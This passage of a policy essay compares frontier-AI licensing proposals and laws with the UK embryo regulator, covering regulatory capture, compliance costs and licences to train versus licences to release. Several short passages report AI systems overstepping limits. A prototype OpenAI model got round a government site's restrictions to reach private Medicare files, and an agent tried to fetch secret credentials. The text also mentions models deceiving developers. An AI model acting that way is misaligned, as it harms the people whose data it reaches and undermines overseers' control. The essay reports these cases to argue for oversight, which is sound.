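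Kahn reports that rivals welcomed the plan, with Microsoft's chief executive endorsing it and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both calling it thoughtful. Stigler's theory predicts that firms will support rules that suit them. But a company might also support testing because it fears that a competitor's accident would ruin the market for everyone, and the endorsements don't show which motive the rivals had. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected that the plan starts as a voluntary scheme and asked for a clear timetable for making it compulsory, with independent audits.

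Hassabis's plan would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. In most industries, an agreement between competitors to slow down together would count as a cartel. It may be justified here, but someone who gains nothing from the slowdown should decide when it starts and ends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

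If AI firms captured the body that licenses them, they would most likely do it by controlling information. The HFEA can send an application to an embryologist at another university, who can judge it independently. Most people who could judge an application to train a frontier model work for the applicant or its competitors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that outside evaluators now see models only when a company lets them, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get to test its next model. That risk can affect what evaluators choose to test and how they word their reports, even if nobody offers them a bribe or a job.

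The firms' greater wealth increases the risk of capture. Anthropic has suggested that federal rules should cover, among others, developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That is more than 70 times the HFEA's entire budget. A company with that much money can commission a study to answer each of the regulator's findings and hire the officials who wrote them.

An outlook shared with the industry would be harder to detect in an AI authority than in the HFEA, because the authority could be tough on developers and still take its priorities from them. Many evaluators and developers trained in the same university departments and worry about the same risks. That may make evaluators stricter about a model that could help someone build a weapon, but less interested in jobs or privacy, which Nguyen and colleagues think the public would want the authority to examine.

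### Whether licensing protects the leading firms

Guha and colleagues warned that the cost of compliance might protect the leading AI companies from competition. If the tests, security work and legal advice for a licence cost £5 million, they would take up 0.5 per cent of a £1 billion budget but half of a £10 million one. Delay also hurts a small company more, since a start-up with enough money for nine months cannot comfortably wait four months for a decision. A large developer could therefore sincerely ask for strict rules and still benefit from the difficulties they caused its smaller competitors.

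Supporters of licensing reply that the duties need not apply to small companies. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, and mentions start-ups and universities. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes rules limited to developers that train very large models and either pass the $1 billion research threshold or earn more than $500 million a year from AI. For a company earning $500 million, compliance costs of $5 million would be 1 per cent of revenue, which is a nuisance but not enough to keep it out of the market.

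That largely answers the objection about cost, but a successful entrant still has to cross the threshold eventually, and its future would then depend on the licensing body's judgment. Established rivals that have seats on the board, or that helped write the tests, can hurt it more than a fee would. Under Hassabis' plan, the standards body would also choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, including open-weight models. A small change in those benchmarks could bring a cheap competitor's model under the rules.

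Exempting small companies also leaves a gap in safety, because revenue is a poor guide to danger. A firm of 30 people might build a model unusually good at breaking into computers without needing permission under a revenue test. The 1990 Act makes no exception for small laboratories. A power to call in particular models would narrow the gap, but the authority would have to publish its evidence of danger where it safely could. Otherwise, an established company might use the power to make trouble for a smaller one.

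It is hard to tell from the HFEA's record whether licensing protects existing clinics. The HFEA received only three new licence applications in each of the past two years, which could reflect either a barrier to entry or a mature market that already has enough clinics. It doesn't cap the number of clinics. Its members considered regulating prices in 2024 but left the idea out of their strategy for 2025 to 2028, mainly for lack of resources.

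### Capture by government

Ministers can capture a regulator too. They appoint the HFEA's members, and the Act requires the department's approval for any increase in fees. Civil servants observe board meetings and hold regular accountability meetings with the HFEA's leaders. The HFEA had to prepare three versions of its 2026-27 budget because it did not know how large a grant it would get.

Even so, the HFEA has kept pressing for a new Act. In the June debate Baroness Blake, for the government, said again that the parliamentary programme was too full. The HFEA's dependence on ministers has not silenced it, but ministers have little stake in which clinic gets a licence. They would care much more about who may build the most powerful AI models, because those models affect military strength and economic growth.

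Excluding people who have worked in the industry is a common protection against capture by firms, but a government can use it selectively against people from a company it dislikes. Recent appointments at the US federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show this danger. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who became director, resigned after about three months.

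Nguyen and colleagues describe another route to capture. A body that tested every frontier model before release would soon discover things that governments want to keep secret, such as how well a model can attack a power grid. The intelligence services would take an interest, and the body might end up working mainly for them, with little independence from the state even though it had plenty from the companies.

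A licensing power would make ministers more tempted to interfere. A minister could press the authority to delay a licence for a developer that had criticised the government, or to speed one up for a developer that supplied the armed forces. A statute that protected the authority only from industry would not reduce this risk.

### Remedies

A lay majority is easy to require, and the HFEA shows that it can work. It guards best against open favouritism, because the professionals cannot win a vote on their own. FINRA also requires its public governors to outnumber its industry representatives, yet Nguyen and colleagues report continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of their own over time. A lay majority guards less well against being misinformed, so the lay members of an AI authority would need advisers they had chosen themselves. The HFEA is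 recruiting a pool of biostatisticians to help its scientific committee judge the evidence on add-ons, and an AI authority could similarly recruit researchers with no stake in the application.

The choice of funding matters more for AI than for embryos. If five developers equally funded a body with UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year, each would pay £13.2 million. If payment were voluntary, one angry company could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Parliament should also write the levy's formula into the statute, so that ministers could not underfund the authority by refusing an increase, as they could with the HFEA. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry money from funding the people who write the standards. Under their proposal, companies would pay for shared testing equipment through multi-year agreements that also guaranteed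 access to their models, including unreleased ones.

Waiting periods between jobs are expensive. If evaluators who worked for the authority for three years then had to wait a year before joining a developer, few good candidates would accept the job unless the authority paid them for the idle year. It would then pay four years' salary for three years' work, a third more. The authority could save money by applying the rule only to senior staff and to people who had handled a particular company's application. Recruits from industry need a rule too, such as a two-year bar on judging a former employer. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluation to offer a stable career, which would make jobs at the companies less attractive to evaluators.

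Published reasons help outsiders detect every kind of capture. Anyone can read which HFEA members work for clinics, and since January 2026 the HFEA has planned to update its published decisions on clinics every week. An AI authority could not publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model makes a weapon would itself be dangerous. It could publish the result and the reasons for its decision, give the developer a fuller report, and keep the most sensitive details secret. The statute should define what belongs in each category, since officials tend to classify more than they need to.

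Rights of appeal protect a developer from a spiteful minister or a rival on the board, but they can also make a cautious regulator lenient, because a refusal can lead to a hearing while an approval usually does not. The 1990 Act gives no appeal to a member of the public who thinks the HFEA should have refused a licence, so the Quintavalles had to challenge the HFEA's powers through the ordinary courts. An AI statute could let recognised public interest groups appeal against a licence, with a short time limit so that they could not delay every training run.

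Separating the tester from the licensor would do the most to limit the companies' control of information. UK AISI could test the models, and a different body could decide on the licences. A company that wanted a dangerous model approved would then have to influence both, or persuade the licensing body to ignore a result that the tester had published. The separation would achieve little if both bodies depended on the companies' goodwill, so the statute would have to give the tester its own funding and a legal right to examine any model that needed a licence.

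## What AI laws and approval schemes have shown so far

A licensing statute has to specify when a developer needs permission. The HFEA requires scientists to get permission before they start work on an embryo. Most AI rules take effect when a company releases a model, or later, so a developer can train a model and use it internally for months without permission.

### Permission to train and permission to release

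The best-known case for licensing both development and deployment is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies. They wanted licences only for the most dangerous activities, and thought licensing could be excessive for the models of that year. A licence to deploy would work like drug approval, in which a company has to show test results before it can sell. They doubted that this would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use new models internally first, and a developer might never release a model if it can sell what the model produces. A licence to develop could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a large training run. American law already requires permission of this kind for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous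 pathogens.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers planning the largest training runs get approval before they start training and again before they deploy the finished model. The regulator would keep monitoring the model in use. ControlAI also proposes requiring a licence before training, for runs above 10²⁵ operations.

Before training, a regulator would have only the developer's plans and track record, and results from smaller models. It could check whether the data centre was secure and whether somebody had the authority to stop the run, but it would have to guess what the model would be able to do. Once the model was trained, the regulator could test it before release.

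However, a regulator that decides only at release will face much more pressure to compromise than one that decides before training, because a refusal would stop the developer from selling a model it has already paid to train. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent. The computing would cost about $140 million. The developer would also still have the model after a refusal, and could go on using it internally unless the law covered that too.

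An AI authority could decide quickly on applications to train, and save its long examination for the release, by borrowing a rule from American drug regulation. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. This would be weaker than the HFEA's power, since an overworked office would let some applications through by missing the deadline.

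### Feasibility, open research and free speech

Daniel Carpenter, a leading scholar of drug regulation, and Carson Ezell doubted in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval would suit frontier models if a government copied it unchanged. A drug is a single fixed substance, whereas developers keep changing their models and other firms build products on them. Trials can estimate how often a drug harms patients, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms from a model. Salvador, who favours approval, also counts reliable testing among the main difficulties, along with deciding when a model is ready and stopping companies from releasing one without permission.

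These difficulties mostly concern the release decision. A licence to train can depend on things an inspector can check today, such as who can copy the weights and whether the model can reach the internet. The regulator would then be licensing the precautions, without claiming to know how dangerous the model will be. This would reassure the public less than the HFEA's licences do, but the regulator could start work before better tests exist.

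Academics and open-source developers worry instead that licences would confine AI research to a few rich companies. A compute threshold removes part of this worry. At the prices above, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Hardly any university laboratory can spend that much on one experiment, so almost all academic training would not need ControlAI's licence for now.

The harder case is a company that wants to publish the weights of a model above the threshold. Outside researchers learn a great deal from open weights because they can examine the parameters directly and repeat one another's experiments. They would lose this if the authority refused permission, but the authority could not reverse publication once it had happened. It could let selected researchers study the weights on secure machines first and decide about publication a year later. Many academics would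 find this a poor substitute because their access would depend on being selected.

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish also raises a constitutional problem. Courts call such a requirement a "prior restraint" and rarely accept one. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his code was a form of expression and that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A developer that wanted to publish model weights would make much the same argument as Bernstein.

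Supporters of licensing can reply that programmers read encryption code and learn from it, but nobody reads a file of 100 billion weights, which is of little use until a computer runs it. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order dealt with what the program did and not with any idea it expressed. Training is further from speech than publication because it happens inside a data centre. A licence to train, which is closer to what the HFEA does, might therefore survive a legal challenge more easily than a licence to release.

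In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court also held that a prior restraint is acceptable only if the censor decides quickly, bears the burden of justifying a ban and gets a prompt ruling from a judge. A legislature could write all three requirements into an AI statute. The problem is mainly American, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

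### American approval without a licensing statute

In 2026 the United States government began to influence which models companies released, although Congress had passed no law giving it that task. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June that led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both.

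The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing. Its main evidence is how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI previewed the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

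Formally, the administration says nobody needs its permission, and its order disclaims any intention to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls starkly contradict this. But the disclaimer covers only what one section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department has separate powers over exports. An official could therefore consistently maintain that the framework is voluntary and that the controls on Anthropic were a security measure. The think tank, which opposes the administration politically, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

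OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with a purely voluntary scheme, because the officials' request had much the same effect as a licence, at least for GPT-5.6. The company wanted to launch, waited, and launched widely after officials agreed. It may have shared their concerns about hacking, and outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused, but it had just seen a competitor's models become unavailable to the public.

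The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, so a developer's competitors and the public cannot see which models it covers, what tests they must pass or how long officials may take. By contrast, an embryologist can read in the 1990 Act what the HFEA will ask and how to appeal if it refuses.

Such safeguards matter most when the applicant and the government are on bad terms. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". That history does not show that the export controls were a punishment, but without published reasons, Anthropic's supporters can believe they were and the administration cannot easily prove them wrong. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give only one political party access to a new model before an election.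 Requiring officials to publish their criteria and apply them to everyone would make this much harder to do quietly.

An appeal would also give companies a stronger remedy than they have under export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the statute that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court, although they can still bring constitutional claims. Congress wrote that exemption with weapons and sensitive technology in mind, and it is poorly suited to decisions about whether the public may use a chatbot.

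The informal method was fast, however. The reported approval came 12 days after the preview of GPT-5.6, while the HFEA allows itself four months for most research applications. A statute could keep some of that speed by letting officials restrict a model immediately for, say, 30 days, provided they gave reasons and a court could lift the restriction. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

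### A breach during training

American officials were concentrating on releases, but in the same month that they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, a prototype OpenAI model still in training broke into an Australian government website. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the model was looking for health statistics, got round the site's restrictions and reached a section holding private files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. The site was an older portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data.

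Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct consequences as minor. The breach is the clearest case so far for regulating models before release. A law that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered the prototype, which was not on sale. A training licence could have required OpenAI to keep the model off the open internet and to have someone check the barrier. The barrier might still have failed, but OpenAI would have had to explain why to a regulator in June.

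OpenAI's long silence would probably not have broken California's frontier AI law either. That law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has a very similar list of incidents but doesn't require a loss of control to cause death or injury, so the Medicare breach would be much more likely to count under it.

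On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate on frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the proposed duties. Frontier companies would have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", manage serious risks, let independent evaluators test their models, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from Australia's AI Safety Institute. Ministers have not yet published a draft bill, a threshold or a starting date.

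These duties would cover training, but they would not amount to a licensing scheme. The announcement applies to companies that "wish to operate in Australia", so Parliament could create a licence by letting the regulator exclude companies that fail its tests. So far, ministers have promised only "significant penalties", which a company would pay after breaking the rules.

An Australian government review of OpenAI's Medicare breach made 18 recommendations, and ministers accepted them all. One, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, is to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply if a company's model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The 1990 Act sets a similar standard for embryologists, who can learn what is reasonable from their licence conditions and the code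 of practice, but Australian developers have nothing comparable yet.

The offence could also discourage reporting. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement does not limit how the government may use what a company admits in an incident report. A developer that fears prosecution has good reason to describe a near miss vaguely, or to decide it was not an incident. The review recommended exploring protections for companies that report, and Parliament would need to settle those before creating the offence.

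### One training run under several laws

Suppose an American developer has earned $3 billion over the past three years and spent $6 billion on AI. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it internally for three months and then sells it around the world. Under a statute like the 1990 Act, it would have to apply for a licence and wait for a decision before training the model.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass 10²⁵ operations, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, although a company that goes on to sell the model must assess risks that arise from the model's development. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models on sale, and order companies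 to restrict, withdraw or recall them. These powers would largely not apply to a model that an American company kept in-house.

In California the developer would publish a safety framework, send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and publish a report when it released the model. No official would decide whether the model was safe enough. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the law's nearest equivalent to a fixed limit, but the final version, which lawmakers agreed on with the governor, dropped it.

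The FRONTIER Act would treat this developer as "large" but not "very large". The developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, and hire an independent auditor every year. An outside verifier would assess the developer's precautions only if the developer had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

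This bill would license verifiers, the organisations that assess developers. An official in the Commerce Department would grant a licence to an organisation that could show that it was independent of the industry and that its methods were adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete, or if models that the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored the advice. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to record the faults they find. The official would learn about the models mainly through the verifiers, rather than directly, as a regulator licensing laboratories would.

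The bill also defines acceptable safety by weighing costs and benefits, so a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If this test is simple arithmetic, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion counts as $1 billion, and a model with expected benefits of $2 billion would pass. The benefits and the disaster might fall on different people. By contrast, the 14-day rule applies to embryo research however large the expected benefits are.

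The table compares these laws and bills, along with the draft Anthropic has offered to Congress. American law normally lets a company challenge a federal agency's final decision in court unless Congress has barred such challenges, as it did for export controls.

| Scheme | Legal status | Trigger | Stage | Who decides | Power to refuse or halt | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates the model | Supply in the EU, with earlier notice | European Commission | No prior approval; can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | EU courts |
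| California | In force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million a year | Release, with some reports on internal use | The developer; the Attorney General can sue | None; fines only | State courts |
| New York | Passed; applies from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Mainly release | The developer, under a new state office; the Attorney General can sue | None; fines only | State courts |
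| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and AI spending | Internal use and release, through the developer's framework | The developer, with auditors or licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department can refuse or revoke a verifier's licence | Federal courts by default |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | Very large training runs, plus $1 billion in research spending or $500 million in revenue | Before release | A federal agency | Dario Amodei wants it to be able to block releases | Federal courts by default |
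| Australia's plan | Announced November 2026; no draft bill | "Frontier AI" companies operating there; no threshold yet | Development and deployment | A new regulator, with technical advice from the AI Safety Institute | Penalties announced, but no licence | Undecided |

None of these schemes requires a developer to get permission before it starts training. China has the longest experience of approval before release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules mostly govern what a chatbot may tell people, and they exempt research that does not provide a service to the public.

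### British proposals and the cyber security bill

British regulators can act against harmful uses of AI but cannot stop a model from being released. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission have no power to refuse or pre-approve an AI product. Their representatives told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that they needed money and better coordination more than a single new regulator. The committee was not persuaded, and in September it called for an independent AI body set up by statute, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It pointed out that nobody in Britain could require a test before release or block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

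The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the proposal closest to the HFEA in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee found ten gaps in British law. Ministers have not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. No one can demand access to a model, insist on independent checks of a developer's claims, require evidence of safety before release or halt a deployment. The committee also found too little control over training, internal use and containment, no compulsory incident reporting, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to compensation, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

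The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its developer could not control. A material change in a system's abilities or use would require a new assessment. Similarly, the HFEA requires a research team to apply again before using its embryos for a new purpose.

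The committee departs from the 1990 Act on fixed limits. Parliament itself set the 14-day limit in the Act, and ministers cannot extend it. The committee would have ministers decide what risks society should accept, on evidence from UK AISI, and answer to Parliament for the decision. This would cope better with a fast-moving technology, but it would let a minister who wanted investment from an AI company relax the limit that applied to that company. Requiring both Houses to approve any relaxation would bring the scheme closer to the Act and still let ministers tighten a limit quickly.

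A select committee can only recommend a law. Ministers normally reply to such a report within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.

The government has chosen a much smaller step for now. On 19 October it proposed adding a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's purpose is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through regulations after consulting industry.

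Critics disagree about whether the clause does too much or too little. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. For example, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. She objects that the government introduced these powers at the last main stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate. She also fears that developers would keep new models out of Britain, and cites research that, compared with the United States, they already delay or withhold 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

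Jack Miller of HelmGuard, a firm that monitors its own AI agents, thinks the clause does little to address the problem. His article *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. At his firm, an agent tried to fetch secret credentials from live systems, and other defences stopped it. Because no harm followed, a company in that position could choose whether to report it. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

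Smith and Miller may both be right, because a power can be broad once officials are entitled to use it and still be available only after something has gone wrong. The second point matters more for a body modelled on the HFEA, because the HFEA does most of its work before that point. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is also fair. Parliament debated embryo research for years before it gave anyone power over it, whereas here the most important choices would be made later, in regulations.

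When MPs debated the bill in November, it had already passed through the Lords with a clause covering AI agents, but the clause did not create a licensing scheme. The government had resisted an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones for a "kill switch", a power to intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes the government's answer that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is true of models running abroad and of published weights, but it is less convincing for data centres in Britain, which the same bill puts under Ofcom's supervision if they are large enough. A separate data centre would qualify at one megawatt, far below the size needed for frontier training, so Ofcom's records would give any later AI authority a useful list of sites to inspect.

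Another bill before Parliament contains the absolute ban that these measures lack. ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would prohibit any system that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone might use to build such a system. Like the 14-day rule, the ban allows no exceptions, but an inspector could hardly confirm that a system had this ability until it was too late. Most of the practical control would therefore come from the rules on precursors. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play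 Catch Up* gave it little chance because it had no government backing.

The next table sets each scheme against the main features of the HFEA.

| Scheme | HFEA features it has | HFEA features it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers in statute; a public body that can inspect and intervene; access to the courts | Permission before work starts; a fixed limit on what anyone may build |
| California and New York laws | Duties in statute; incident reports | Prior permission; official judgment of each model; power to suspend |
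| American practice in 2026 | Officials' agreement before a release, in at least one case | A dedicated statute; published criteria and reasons; a clear appeal; control of training |
| FRONTIER Act | Licences, though for verifiers; regular outside checks | Licences for developers; a fixed limit that benefits cannot outweigh |
| Anthropic's draft, with the power Amodei wants | An agency that can refuse a release | A licence for research |
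| Australia's plan | A dedicated regulator; duties during development | Prior permission; a settled threshold; a code that explains the duties |
| Commons committee's proposal | A dedicated regulator; power to suspend work, including training; reassessment after changes | A licence before every large training run; limits set by Parliament |
| British cyber security clause | Power to investigate | Prior permission; routine inspection; a dedicated regulator |
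| Sobel's bill | An absolute prohibition | A limit that an inspector can readily measure; case-by-case licensing |

The power to pause training, which the Commons committee wants, would come closest to the HFEA's control over research. But embryologists must wait for a licence from the HFEA before they start, whereas developers could keep training unless the committee's proposed regulator told them to stop. The regulator would therefore have to find out about a dangerous run, gather evidence and act before the run finished.
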